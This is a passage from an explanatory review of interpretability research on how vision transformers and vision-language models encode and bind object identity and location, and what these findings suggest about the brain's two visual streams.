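Σ A_ij ‖X_i − X_j‖²

small, under a constraint that stops all patches from getting the same numbers. Strongly linked patches end up with similar lists, and an ordinary clustering step can then sort them into groups. Zhang and colleagues solved an approximate version of this problem for seven attention layers at once, with links between different images as well as within them. They built one graph from the match between queries and keys and another from the similarity of values.

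The value graph grouped patches by category, such as people, animals and vehicles. In street scenes, the query–key graph separated cars, trees and buildings on the left from those on the right. The researchers then measured how well the groups matched 27 categories, how accurately a linear readout recovered each patch's coordinates, and how well the groups matched categories split into left and right halves.

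| Graph | Category score | Coordinate error | Left/right category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query–key | 12.4 | 19.5 | 10.1 |
| Value–value | 25.4 | 43.1 | 5.1 |

Higher scores are better, except for error, where lower is better. Each graph performs better on its own kind of task, which resembles a double dissociation. But the experiments did not remove any part of the network. They showed that different information is easy to extract from each graph, and Stable Diffusion might still use spatial information in its values.

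The left/right task comes closest in this research to testing object location, because the correct answer depends on both what a region is and which side it is on. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also tested final-layer features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. These features gave far more accurate coordinates than either graph, with an error of 3.2, but scored only 6.0 on the left/right task. Information about each patch's position on the grid was evidently not enough to sort objects by side.

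The finding that queries and keys encode layout and the 2026 result that content dominates their comparison seem to conflict partly because the word "content" is ambiguous. The later study counts an object's location as content, and the layout that Zhang and colleagues found in everyday photographs (ground, subject, background and sky) depends on what the patches show. The methods also differ, since clustering favours broad groupings whereas energy measures the size of the products. The later study didn't analyse values. Zhang and colleagues tested the division across images only in Stable Diffusion, so we don't know whether it holds in DINOv2 or a supervised transformer.

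### The "location" heads in CLIP

Some heads in CLIP have a label that sounds like a direct answer to the question of "where". Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, made use of the fact that CLIP's description of an image is a sum. Each layer adds its output to what is already there, and each attention layer's output is in turn a sum over heads and patches. The description is thus roughly

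Σ c_{i,l,h}

with one contribution c for each patch *i*, layer *l* and head *h*, plus smaller terms from the other layers. Those other layers matter little by this route. Replacing all their direct contributions with averages lowered classification accuracy by only 1 to 3 points in three CLIP models. Replacing those of all but the last four attention layers also made little difference.

Because CLIP places images and texts in the same space, the researchers could describe each head in words. They collected a head's outputs for many images, then searched a large pool of sentences for the one whose direction accounted for the most variation in those outputs. They subtracted that direction and repeated the search. The sentences chosen for several heads had a clear theme, such as colours, letters or counting.

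The first five descriptions for the head labelled "Locations" include an urban subway station, a cosy home interior and boating on a lake. Those for "Geo-locations" include the Arizona desert and Seoul. These heads distinguish kinds of scene and parts of the world. A living room is the same "location" whether a dog is on its left or its right, so the labels don't show whether the heads encode an object's position in the image. By the definitions used here, a living room is closer to "what" than to "where". *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied the same procedure to six models and again labelled a "location" head.

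CLIP might have heads that track an object's location, but the procedure could label them only if the pool contained suitable sentences. Object location is easier to see when the contributions are added up separately for each patch, before the final sum over patches merges them. These separate totals show which parts of the image support a given description. Gandelsman and colleagues used them to outline objects, and did so better than earlier methods that used CLIP without further training.

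They also tested some of the labels by intervention. The Waterbirds dataset shows water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land, and a classifier that relies on the background misclassifies birds when the two don't match. Removing the contributions of heads associated with the background raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images from 48% to 73%. The network could name the bird better after losing much of its information about the scene. This separates two kinds of identity, that of the bird and that of the scene, as in the experiments on faces and objects. The result covers only what the heads add directly to the final description, not what they pass to later layers.

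Later work shows a limit of head-by-head analysis. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points out that the convolutional version of CLIP has few heads for the number of concepts it learns, so each head has to encode several. It therefore divides each head's contribution further, by the neurons that feed into it. This agrees with the appendix on modes, where specialisation was finer within heads than between them. A head could handle both the identity and the location of objects through separate modes, and removing the whole head would not reveal that separation.

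## How networks join an object's identity to its place

A network that represents identity and location separately, whether in different units, directions or attention operations, has to combine them before it can output which object is where. How it combines them is evidence about the separation, because a network that never separated them would not need this step.

### The binding problem

Suppose an image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right. One pathway lists the objects (a red square and a blue circle), and another lists the occupied places (left and right). Both lists would be the same if the objects swapped places. Psychologists call the task of assigning features to the right object the binding problem. The problem also arises within object identity, since a list of red, blue, square and circle also fits a blue square and a red circle.

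The pair of mixed units described earlier runs into this problem when an image contains two objects. With activations i + l and i − l, a dog on the right gives (2, 0) and a cat on the left gives (−2, 0). If the activations for the two objects add, the total is (0, 0). A dog on the left and a cat on the right give (0, 2) and (0, −2), which also add to (0, 0). A third unit with activation i × l, which responds to a conjunction of identity and location, would distinguish the two images because its total is 2 for the first and −2 for the second.

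However, using one unit for each conjunction would take 10,000 units for 100 objects in 100 places, compared with 200 for separate lists of objects and places. A network can use fewer units if it stops the activations of different objects from adding up. Feature maps and patch tokens do this by default, because the features of the square stay in the cells that cover it. A network can also add the same tag to everything that belongs to one object.

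### Whether two patches show the same object

Most objects cover many patches, so a vision transformer has to work out which patches go together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether pretrained transformers record this. Their probe takes the activations x and y of two patches and estimates the probability that both belong to the same object:

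σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here W is a symmetric matrix of learned weights and σ is the sigmoid function. The researchers call the probe quadratic because it multiplies one patch's activations by the other's, much as an attention score does.

The quadratic probe did much better than a linear probe, σ(w · x + w · y + b), which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the network represents the relation in quadratic form. But this linear probe would fail even if the network had a perfect record of every object. Suppose w · x is s_A for patches of object A and s_B for patches of object B. Pairs within A then score 2s_A, pairs within B score 2s_B, and mixed pairs score s_A + s_B. That is the average of the other two scores, so the probe can't score mixed pairs lower than both, as it would need to do to separate them from pairs within one object.

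A probe that first sorted each patch into a category and then compared the categories did worse than the quadratic probe, which suggests that the network distinguishes one car from another, not just cars from boats. A quadratic probe that could only multiply each activation by its counterpart in the other patch also did worse, so the signal seems to be spread over combinations of units.

The researchers used photographs of everyday scenes, each divided into 1,369 patches. Always answering "different" was right for 72.6% of pairs of patches, and a threshold on the distance between the two patches' embeddings was right for 77.16%. The table lists the quadratic probe's best accuracy in each model, with depth running from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

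| Model | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Small | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2, Base | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2, Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2, Giant | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| Supervised, Large | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP, Large | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE, Large | 76.3% | 0.13 |

Training clearly matters, because the Large models have similar architectures but very different scores. MAE scored low, even though Pawlowsky and colleagues could read token position from a smaller MAE model about as well as from DINOv2. Readable position is evidently not enough to group patches into objects.

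To study the geometry of the signal, Li and colleagues used four copies of the same red car, each aligned with the patch grid in the same way. Matching patches look identical, so subtracting their activations should leave mostly the information that distinguishes the copies. Subtracting the first car's activations from those of the other three produced three clusters, clearly separate in three dimensions. The researchers conclude that the network encodes object membership in a small subspace, on top of the features that describe appearance.

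However, a map of the grid could produce the same clusters even if the network had no record of objects. Every patch of the second car lies at the same distance and in the same direction from its counterpart in the first, so the difference between counterparts would be constant on a flat map like the one other researchers found in DINOv2's position code. Attention also can't tell identical patches apart without position embeddings, so whatever distinguishes the copies must come from token position.

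This dependence on position may explain why the distinction doesn't last. In an image with two identical cars, the probe gave low same-object scores to pairs of patches from different cars before layer 12, but the scores then rose, and many were close to 1 by the final layer. A probe for patch coordinates also became markedly less accurate around layer 21. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to tell similar objects apart and later discards it in favour of category. The two changes happen at similar depths, but the researchers didn't test whether one causes the other.

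They intervened on the binding signal at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, using the probe to extract the binding part of each patch's activations and then shuffling these parts among the patches. They then retrained simple readouts to outline either regions by category or individual objects, and separately measured the DINO training loss.

| Share of patches shuffled | Score for categories | Score for individual objects | Training loss |
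|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| All | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |

Shuffling every patch lowered the category readout's score by about a ninth and the individual-object readout's score by about a fifth, as one would expect if the signal helps to tell objects apart. In the reverse experiment, the researchers gave each patch the average binding vector of its true object. The individual-object score rose to 37.02%, while the category score fell to 43.59%.

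These results make it likely that the signal is useful, but Li and colleagues don't report the effect of shuffling a random subspace of the same size, so some of the damage may come from disturbing the activations in any way. They also say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks. The evidence that attention uses the signal is modest. In the middle layers, same-object scores correlated with the next layer's attention weights at 0.16 to 0.20.

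### Forming objects before comparing them

In an earlier study, *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) followed objects through pretrained transformers fine-tuned to compare them. The simpler task was to decide whether two coloured shapes were the same. The harder task was to decide whether two pairs of shapes had the same relation, so two matching pairs or two mismatched pairs counted as "same". CLIP and DINOv2 models reached at least 97% accuracy on new images.

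In CLIP, patches of the same object first exchanged information mainly with each other, most strongly at layer 3. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked at layer 6 in the simpler task and layer 5 in the harder one. In the harder task, attention between the pairs peaked after that. The network thus seemed to form objects before comparing them.

Lepori and colleagues tested these stages with three interventions:

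- **Exchanging a property.** They searched for a subspace that carried shape and another that carried colour, then replaced one object's shape with that of an object in another image. If the replacement made two mismatched objects match, the network's answer should change to "same". This worked in the early layers without disturbing colour, but from layer 5 onwards it did no better than chance.
- **Inserting an invented property.** The comparison still worked fairly well on sums of two real shape or colour vectors and less well on blends of them. It failed on random vectors, so the network had not just memorised particular objects, but its comparison was not fully abstract either.
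- **Changing an intermediate judgement.** In the harder task, adding a "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 reliably reversed the network's judgement of that pair. In deeper layers it did not, although a probe could still read the judgement there.

The two stages don't appear in every transformer. One trained from scratch on the harder task scored 50.1%, which is chance. Adding two training goals, one encouraging separate subspaces for shape and colour and the other encouraging staged attention, raised accuracy to 94.1%. Neither goal alone raised it above 54.4%.

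Shape and colour are both part of an object's identity, and the correct answer in these tasks doesn't depend on location, so the study doesn't separate "what" from "where". But in the early layers, location binds an object's features together. When the researchers edited the tokens covering one object to change its colour, the edit affected the right object because its shape and colour were stored in the same tokens. After layer 6, object patches attended mostly to background tokens, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that processing may have moved there. If so, the network would need some other way to keep track of which features belong to which object.

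### Position identifiers in vision-language models

To answer a question about an object, a vision-language model has to retrieve that object's features from the image. Its image encoder produces tokens, which a language model processes together with the question. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B, retrieves these features. They showed it several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one, and the model had to complete the caption.

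At the last word before the answer, the missing object's location was easiest to decode around layer 19. Its colour and shape became clear only in layers 23 to 27. This order suggests that the model first computes where the object is and then retrieves what is there.

To test this, the researchers used images of two objects and copied the outputs of individual attention heads from one image to another. In the first test, they copied from an image in which the objects had swapped places. If a head carries the missing object's location, copying its output should make the model retrieve the features of the object in the other place. Heads in layers 18 to 21 had this effect. In the second test, they copied from an image in which a different object was in the missing object's place. Copying the outputs of heads in layers 21 to 27 shifted the model's answer towards the new object's colour.

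The most direct test altered the keys that attention uses to find image patches. Four objects, each covering four patches, sat in a grid of two by two, and the model had to give the colour of a named shape. The researchers calculated the average difference between the keys at places A and B over many images,

D = average of (K_B − K_A)

and then used it to exchange the places of two objects in a new image:

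K_A → K_A + D and K_B → K_B − D

If the model finds objects by place, it should report the colour of the object at B when asked about the object at A. When the researchers changed the keys in layers 21 to 28, the model did so in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of places. The same change was far less effective in earlier layers or in all layers at once.

Assouel and colleagues call these labels position IDs and compare them with tags that text-only language models use to track which attribute belongs to which name. The objects filled the same patches in every image, so D may be only the difference between two token positions, and blank patches might have given a similar result. Even so, the experiment shows how a token's position in the grid can become an object's location when the model selects it as the place of the named shape.

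*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* found that the last token's state carried a place before it carried a colour. The study copied the token's whole state from a run on one image into a run on a second. Copying at layers up to 19 changed nothing. Copying at layers 20 to 22 made the model give the colour of the second image's square in the place that had been correct in the first. After layer 22, the model gave the first image's answer.

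*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that words in the question can also carry place labels. In one example, two images had the same objects in the same places but with their colours exchanged. Swapping the activations of the colour words between the images changed the model's answer, but swapping those of the word "backpack" had no effect, since the backpack was in the same place in both. According to the paper, each colour word carried a label for the place where its colour appeared, and the model matched this label with the place of the backpack.

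*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) tested location labels in three models and found that, for questions about relative position, the objects' places came from the image and the choice of reference object came from the question. When the objects had changed places, restoring the image tokens did most to recover the original answer. When the question had reversed which object was the reference, restoring the representations of the objects' names did most to recover it.

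### How researchers trace a circuit

The experiments on vision-language models identify important heads and tokens, but a circuit also includes the connections between components. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, developed a method for finding such circuits in vision transformers. Because the outputs of a transformer's heads and layers add up, as in CLIP, the method can treat each component's contribution to a later one as an edge in a graph. It has four steps:

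1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, and make a corrupted copy in which another program has painted over the object with plausible background.
2. Run the network on both images and store what each component contributes.
3. Replace the contribution along one edge with its corrupted version. If the score for the correct category hardly changes, leave that edge out of the circuit, then move on to the next.
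4. Run the network with clean contributions only along the remaining edges, and measure how often it still gives the correct category.

The third step is activation patching applied to edges, and the fourth measures faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit alone reproduces the network's behaviour. With a circuit C, the input to component v is

Σ_u [i_uv r_u(clean) + (1 − i_uv) r_u(corrupted)]

where r_u is the contribution of component u, and i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to C and 0 otherwise. Suppose three components contribute 3, 1 and 0.5 on the clean image and 0, 1 and 0.4 on the corrupted one. If only the first edge is in the circuit, v receives 3 + 1 + 0.4 = 4.4. That is close to the clean total of 4.5 and far from the corrupted total of 1.4, so the circuit has kept most of what distinguishes the images.

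Edges allow finer distinctions than whole components, because one head may send information to two later components for different purposes. In a supervised transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges classified images of their category almost perfectly. They were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits from the best competing method. But accuracy was measured only on images of the target category, so a circuit that favoured its category on every image would also score well. Żukowska and colleagues report that combined circuits for two categories could tell the two apart without further training, which partly answers this concern.

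Circuits for related categories, such as two breeds of corgi, shared more edges than circuits for unrelated ones. But when the search was repeated for a single category with different images, the resulting circuits shared only 60% to 80% of the edges found in either. If two circuits were the same size, each shared about 75% to 89% of its edges with the other. The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy in the network and suggest that each search finds one of several plausible circuits. A difference between one identity circuit and one location circuit would therefore mean little without repeated searches for each.

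They also used circuits to change CLIP's behaviour. Large printed words in an image misled the model in 39.1% of cases. Suppressing the directions associated with the words, only along the edges of the relevant circuits, reduced this to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect. CLIP evidently processes printed words and pictured objects differently enough that one can be suppressed while largely sparing the other, but both are sources of information about identity.

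### What the published circuits cover

The circuits in *Seeing Through Circuits* don't separate identity from location because of how the images were corrupted. Painting over a dog, for example, removes the evidence of both what it is and where it is. Researchers would have to replace the dog with a cat in the same place to trace identity alone. To trace location alone, they would have to move the dog, and the network would have to output its location. Żukowska and colleagues say that circuits for tasks such as grounding (finding the part of an image that a phrase describes) remain largely unexplored.

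*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) comes closest to a circuit that joins place and object. It builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of heads, and scores their faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the score for the correct category, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ an empty circuit. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, faithfulness was 94.1% in a supervised transformer, compared with 61.4% for circuits made of single neurons and 30.2% for random sets of features.

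One of its circuits leads to a feature in layer 3 that is active on the left side of objects. Narrow position features in the first layer feed a broader one in the next, which contributes to the "left side" feature along with other inputs. This is a plausible case of token position joining information about an object. But the feature marks a part of the object, which could be anywhere in the image. The circuit was also traced for one feature rather than for a network's answer about location, and one of its inputs was activity that the autoencoder did not capture.

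The method averages each feature over all patches, which makes the circuits easier to read but, like global pooling, loses most information about where the feature was active. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also averages over patches. It traces how CLIP and DINO models recognise abstract ideas in icons, such as anger from a picture of fire, so location isn't part of the task. Published circuits for vision transformers mostly explain classification, and none of these studies compares a complete circuit for identity with one for location.

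### One code or two

There are two ways to read the evidence on binding. On one reading, a network has separate codes for object and place and joins them by addition, so the vector for object o at place p is

v(o, p) = a(o) + b(p)

A network might represent an object in a place by adding a vector for the object to a vector b for the place, or it might use a separate vector for each combination, with no part that stands for the place alone. If the vectors add, the difference between left and right is b(left) − b(right) for every object, so adding a difference measured on squares to the representation of a circle should also change the circle's encoded location. This generally won't work if each combination has its own vector.

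The key-swapping experiment supports addition, because an average difference over many images reliably redirected the model in individual images. But the experiment used simple shapes in four fixed places, and photographs may be less orderly. The result also fits with shared units, since the same image tokens and the same keys carried both object and place.

Errors in the same model show that location is not entirely independent of identity. Assouel and colleagues compared images in which many objects shared colours or shapes with images of more distinct objects. When objects shared features, the model represented location more weakly and was less accurate. They then replaced the last token's state at layer 18 with an average state from images that had more distinct objects and the same target location.

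| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Shared colours may disrupt the location code because it is not fully independent of identity. They could also do so if the two codes were separate. The model has to find the objects named in the caption by their features, and when several objects are red, looking up "red" could return a blurred location. The replacement's effect fits this second explanation, since it supplied a location averaged over different objects. Assouel and colleagues leave the cause open.

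Single neurons that respond to both shape and place could suggest a combined code. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) recorded the responses of 24,576 neurons in CLIP's image encoder to 500 pictures of simple shapes. One neuron preferred circles, pentagons and the middle of the image. The researchers suspect that such mixing causes binding errors, such as highlighting both a red square and a green circle in response to "a green square". Pairs of features that shared more neurons were harder to tell apart in CLIP's output, but the researchers call the correlation weak.

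Each neuron's preferences were identified by counting features in the 30 images that activated it most. This count can't distinguish a neuron that responds only to circles in the middle from one that responds to circles anywhere and to anything in the middle. Only the first would encode a conjunction of shape and position, which would help with binding rather than hinder it. The second could be part of an additive code like that of the two mixed units.

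A network can also bind features without using place. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that models trained only on text kept track of objects in a written list mainly by their order, while models also trained on images mainly matched the objects' content, even when the input was text. This shows that training can change which binding mechanism a network uses for the same kind of task, but it doesn't contradict the work on position IDs, because order in a list is not location in an image.

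Most of the evidence that networks add the codes for identity and place comes from the language-model part of vision-language models, which has to answer questions about particular objects. A network that only names the main object in an image doesn't have to do this, so its encoder might combine identity and place differently. Researchers could test for addition more directly in an object detector. They could measure the average difference between its internal vectors for one set of objects in two places, then add that difference to the vector of a new object. If the codes are separate and add up, the predicted box should move while the category stays the same.

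## What network results are taken to show about the brain's two streams

Much of the research on identity and location in networks aims to explain the brain. If a network develops separate parts for two tasks, researchers may take this as a clue to why the primate brain has a ventral and a dorsal stream. If the same features serve both tasks, they may take that as a reason to doubt the division. Either way, the argument runs roughly like this:

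1. A network optimised for a task develops a certain organisation.
2. Evolution or learning has optimised the brain for a similar task.
3. The network's activations predict the brain's responses.
4. The brain's organisation therefore has the same cause as the network's.

The conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true, because different causes can produce the same organisation. A network that develops two streams shows that its training is one possible cause of this organisation. To argue that it is the actual cause in the brain, researchers also need to show that networks trained on other tasks or under other constraints fit the brain less well.

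### Both kinds of information in both streams

The argument assumes a division in the brain that is less clean than the labels "what" and "where" suggest. Han and Sereno review evidence of selectivity for shape in the dorsal stream and for spatial properties in the ventral stream. *Temporal asymmetries and interactions between dorsal and ventral visual pathways* reports that, in people, an object's category could be decoded about equally well from either pathway, with accuracy peaking at 35.2% for the dorsal pathway and 34.9% for the ventral one. Accuracy also rose above chance earlier in the dorsal pathway, 66 milliseconds after the image appeared compared with 94 in the ventral pathway. As with networks, successful decoding doesn't show that the dorsal stream uses this information.

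Recordings from monkeys, published in 2016, raise a similar difficulty for the ventral stream. The researchers used 5,760 pictures of 64 objects, which varied in position, size and pose and appeared against unrelated backgrounds. They trained linear readouts on the responses of neurons in two ventral areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which lies further along the stream. Position, size and pose were all easier to read from IT than from earlier areas, although one might expect information about position to fade as recognition depends less on where an object appears.

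A network trained only to categorise objects showed the same trend, with its top hidden layer giving the best readout of every property. Training for identity therefore doesn't force a system to discard location. But the trend may not continue to the output, because the last two layers of Xie and colleagues' category-trained networks had lost some information about location. In monkeys, information about pose and background becomes easier to separate from identity in higher ventral areas, so the recordings don't show that IT mixes the variables inseparably.

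### How fourteen networks differ from the human brain

Two systems can contain the same information but arrange it differently. *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks* describes two such differences between the human brain and 14 convolutional networks. The brain and the networks differ in how strongly they encode an object's identity relative to its other features, and in how well they preserve the relations between objects when the objects change.

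If a car's activations are closer to a chair's than to a cat's when all three objects appear at the top of an image, an invariant representation keeps this ordering when they appear at the bottom. This kind of invariance increases from lower to higher visual areas in people, but decreases from lower to higher layers in the 14 networks.

This result also bears on whether networks add their codes for identity and location. With an additive code, two objects at the same place share a location vector, which cancels out when their representations are compared. Moving all the objects to the same new place would therefore leave the distances between their representations unchanged. If those distances change in a network's late layers, the code there can't be purely additive. The evidence for addition described earlier came from vision-language models, so these classifiers may work differently.

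The researchers suggest, but did not test, that networks may group all images of an object under one label by brute force, without preserving its relations to other objects. The opposite trends still show that training a network to categorise objects is not enough to reproduce the brain's arrangement. This weakens any argument that networks and the brain are organised alike because they perform the same task. The 2020 comparison covers only convolutional networks trained for categorisation, so it leaves open whether other networks would do better.

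### Two pathways trained to predict video

Networks trained on video offer a more direct test of how two streams might arise. Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021), in *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, asked whether a single training goal could produce both ventral-like and dorsal-like features. They trained two networks to predict their internal representations of later parts of a video from those of earlier parts. One had a single pathway. The other split after its first layer into two identical pathways, each with half as many channels as the single pathway, and joined them again at the end.

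The researchers compared the networks with recordings from five areas of mouse visual cortex, made while the mice watched films. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which works in three steps:

1. For every pair of short video clips, calculate how similar a layer's responses to the two clips are.
2. Do the same for the neurons in a brain area.
3. Measure how well the two sets of similarities agree.

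They expressed the agreement as a percentage of the noise ceiling, which is the agreement between recordings of the same area in different mice. They treated three of the areas as ventral and two as dorsal.

| Training | Pathways | Match to ventral areas | Match to the most dorsal area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | One | Better than untrained | No better than untrained |
| Prediction | Two | Better than untrained | Much better than untrained |
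| Action labels | One or two | Better than untrained | Poor |

With two pathways and prediction, one pathway came to resemble the ventral areas and the other the dorsal areas. The improvement was clearest in the most dorsal area. In the other dorsal area, the best match was about the same with one pathway as with two. Using more than two pathways didn't improve the results.

In the control networks, which were trained to label the action in the same kind of video, both pathways became ventral-like. Having two pathways was therefore not enough to produce the specialisation, and neither was prediction on its own.

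The specialised pathways were also better at different tasks. Linear readouts recognised objects more accurately from the ventral-like pathway, and the direction of a moving field of dots more accurately from the dorsal-like one. When only 20% of the dots moved together, the dorsal-like readout still picked the right direction from four options just under 40% of the time. When 50% moved together, showing more frames helped the dorsal-like pathway but not the ventral-like one. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, but the researchers didn't ablate either pathway to see what the network could do without it. The dot task also tests motion, so the experiment doesn't show that either pathway specialised in object location.

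Bakhtiari and colleagues attribute the result to competition between features. To predict a video, a network needs some features that track an object's shape regardless of its motion and others that track motion regardless of shape. A single pathway mostly learns the shape features, perhaps because they reduce the training error more. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of feature are mutually exclusive. However, Blake Richards, a co-author, noted in a talk of the same title (Richards, 2022) that the single-pathway network had a few dorsal-like units, which fits competition better than strict incompatibility.

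The two-pathway network achieved similar accuracy to the single-pathway network with about a third fewer weights (285,000 versus 435,000). The correct answer was among the network's top three choices 93.5% of the time with two pathways and 94.6% with one, which was not a significant difference.

### What the mouse result explains

The designers supplied the two pathways, so the experiment helps explain why two existing pathways might take on different functions, but not why a brain would have two in the first place. Richards also left open whether evolution or early learning does the optimising in the brain.

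Prediction may not be the only training goal that produces these pathways. Bakhtiari and colleagues acknowledge that other supervised tasks might produce both kinds, and Richards mentioned further work in which training to estimate self-motion gave a good fit to the primate dorsal stream. If both goals lead to dorsal-like features, we can't tell from a good fit to the dorsal stream which of them shaped the brain.

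Mice are also an imperfect stand-in for primates. *What and Where* describes the functional differences between the mouse streams as relatively subtle compared with those in primates. The mouse streams do differ clearly in coverage, with dorsal areas covering the lower part of the visual field and ventral areas the upper part. Some of the difference in their responses to a film may therefore come from which part of the picture they cover. Han, Vermaercke and Bonin (2022), in *Diversity of spatiotemporal coding reveals specialized visual processing streams*, still found specialisation when they recorded more than 30,000 neurons in eight mouse areas. Dorsal and ventral areas responded in complementary ways to motion speed and spatial patterns. The dorsal areas also had distinct specialisations among themselves, so even in mice a division into two may be too simple.

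A model's match with the brain is even weaker evidence about how the two streams arose when its designers also choose each pathway's input. Fadaei, Maleki and Dehaqani (2026), in *Brain-Aligned Multi-Stream Video Transformers with Sparse Self-Selection*, gave a "what" stream few frames at high resolution and a "where" stream many frames at low resolution. The model's best correlation with human EEG recordings was 0.18, or about 78% of the noise ceiling, and it matched them better than other video transformers did. This result supports the design as a model of human vision, but it can't show that training would have divided the streams, because they received different information from the start.

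### Spatial constraints instead of separate tasks

A different explanation starts from the physical layout of the cortex. In *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, Finzi, Margalit and colleagues compared several models with a large set of human brain scans covering the dorsal, ventral and lateral streams. Researchers added the lateral stream to the original two more recently, and associate it with motion and social information.

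Finzi and colleagues first tested models trained for the behaviour that each stream supposedly supports. These models poorly captured both the responses of the streams and their organisation. A single network trained without labels did better. Its units had places on a simulated sheet of cortex, and its training encouraged neighbouring units to respond similarly. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for functional organization in early and higher ventral visual cortex*, had tested this kind of network on the ventral stream alone. In outline, training reduces

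error on the learning task + α × (difference between the responses of neighbouring units)

where α sets the strength of the spatial constraint. The network predicted the responses of the three streams, their separation in space and their differences in function. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the streams may result from a balance between learning generally useful features and keeping similar units together, rather than from separate behaviours.

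This strongly challenges explanations based on separate tasks, because the successful network had only one task. However, the poor results of the task-trained models are evidence only against the tasks that Finzi and colleagues chose. The dorsal stream might serve a behaviour that those tasks captured poorly.

The spatial constraint keeps similar units together, so it can separate two functions only if the network has learned different features for them. Those features must come from the learning task and the images. The constraint may therefore explain why the functions lie in different places better than it explains why they exist.

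### Three explanations and their predictions

Some researchers see the streams as an optimal solution to conflicting demands. On this view, a brain that could not separate the conflicting tasks would perform them worse or learn them more slowly. Dobs and colleagues make a similar case for face and object recognition. In Mirebrahimi and colleagues' networks, separate late layers reduced interference between recognition and grasping.

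The spatial explanation partly overlaps with this one, because short connections can also be part of an optimal design. The two differ over whether the separation arises from interference or from limits on connections. If networks are not penalized for long connections, the separation should remain if interference causes it, but weaken or disappear if connection limits do, much as Bullinaria's evolved networks became modular under cross-entropy only when he limited their connections.

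The remaining explanation is that "what" and "where" oversimplify a set of general-purpose features. Xie and colleagues take this view because networks trained on either kind of task learned similar intermediate layers. *Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective*, a preprint from 2025, reports that learning to understand how the world changes produced both object features and motion features. It also finds that these features are organised in a highly distributed and continuous way across the cortex. If the features are general-purpose, damage to one region should often impair judgements of both identity and location. The monkey lesions described earlier selectively impaired one task or the other, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this explanation.

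Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, offer a more moderate version. They trained networks from random starting weights to reproduce activity in four human brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies, words or places. Units in the networks became detectors for things such as heads and signs without being given category labels. This selectivity mostly remained when the researchers left out all training images that contained a region's preferred category. They conclude that the regions respond to general patterns that happen to be typical of faces or words.

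The experiment shows that a region's responses to other images are enough to predict much of its selectivity for faces. But the people in the scanner had seen faces all their lives, and removing faces from the network's training images does not remove the effects of that experience on the brain activity the network learned to reproduce. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the selectivity arose. The experiment also concerns categories, so it doesn't test whether identity and location share features.

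### Why similar prediction scores don't settle the matter

These explanations are hard to tell apart partly because of how researchers compare networks with brains. The most common method, similar to Brain-Score, predicts the response of a voxel (a small volume of brain tissue) as a weighted sum of the network's activations.

Suppose a ventral voxel responds only to identity, i, and a dorsal voxel only to location, l. A network with one unit for each variable predicts both voxels perfectly. The network with two mixed units described earlier does too, because weighted sums of its units recover each variable. The two networks get the same score, although only the first has specialised units. Each network can also predict both voxels even though the voxels have nothing in common, because the fitted weights pick out different information for each one. High scores for both streams are therefore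 no evidence that the streams do the same thing.

RSA has a limitation similar to CKA's, because replacing specialised units with mixed ones in this example does not change the pattern of similarities between images.

Networks that differ in training or architecture can get similar brain scores. In Xie and colleagues' study, networks trained on distance scored nearly the same as networks trained on category. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that different architectures predicted responses in human IT equally well once researchers had trained them and fitted them to the data. Their shared design, a deep stack of filters that each covered a small region, seemed to matter more than their differences.

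Khosla and Wehbe's networks had never learned to recognise objects or perform any other visual task, yet they predicted brain activity about as well as a network trained on a million labelled photographs. Prediction accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a network learned a task that the brain also faces. Other measures can distinguish such networks better. For example, after fitting to 100 images from a new person, Khosla and Wehbe's networks reached more than 78% of their final accuracy in three of the four regions, while the network trained on labels reached 60% to 67%.

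### Comparing the brain's dominant components

A possible remedy is a measure that depends on which units or voxels carry a response. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, developed one and applied it to scans of four people looking at photographs. For each stream, they approximated the responses D as

D ≈ RW

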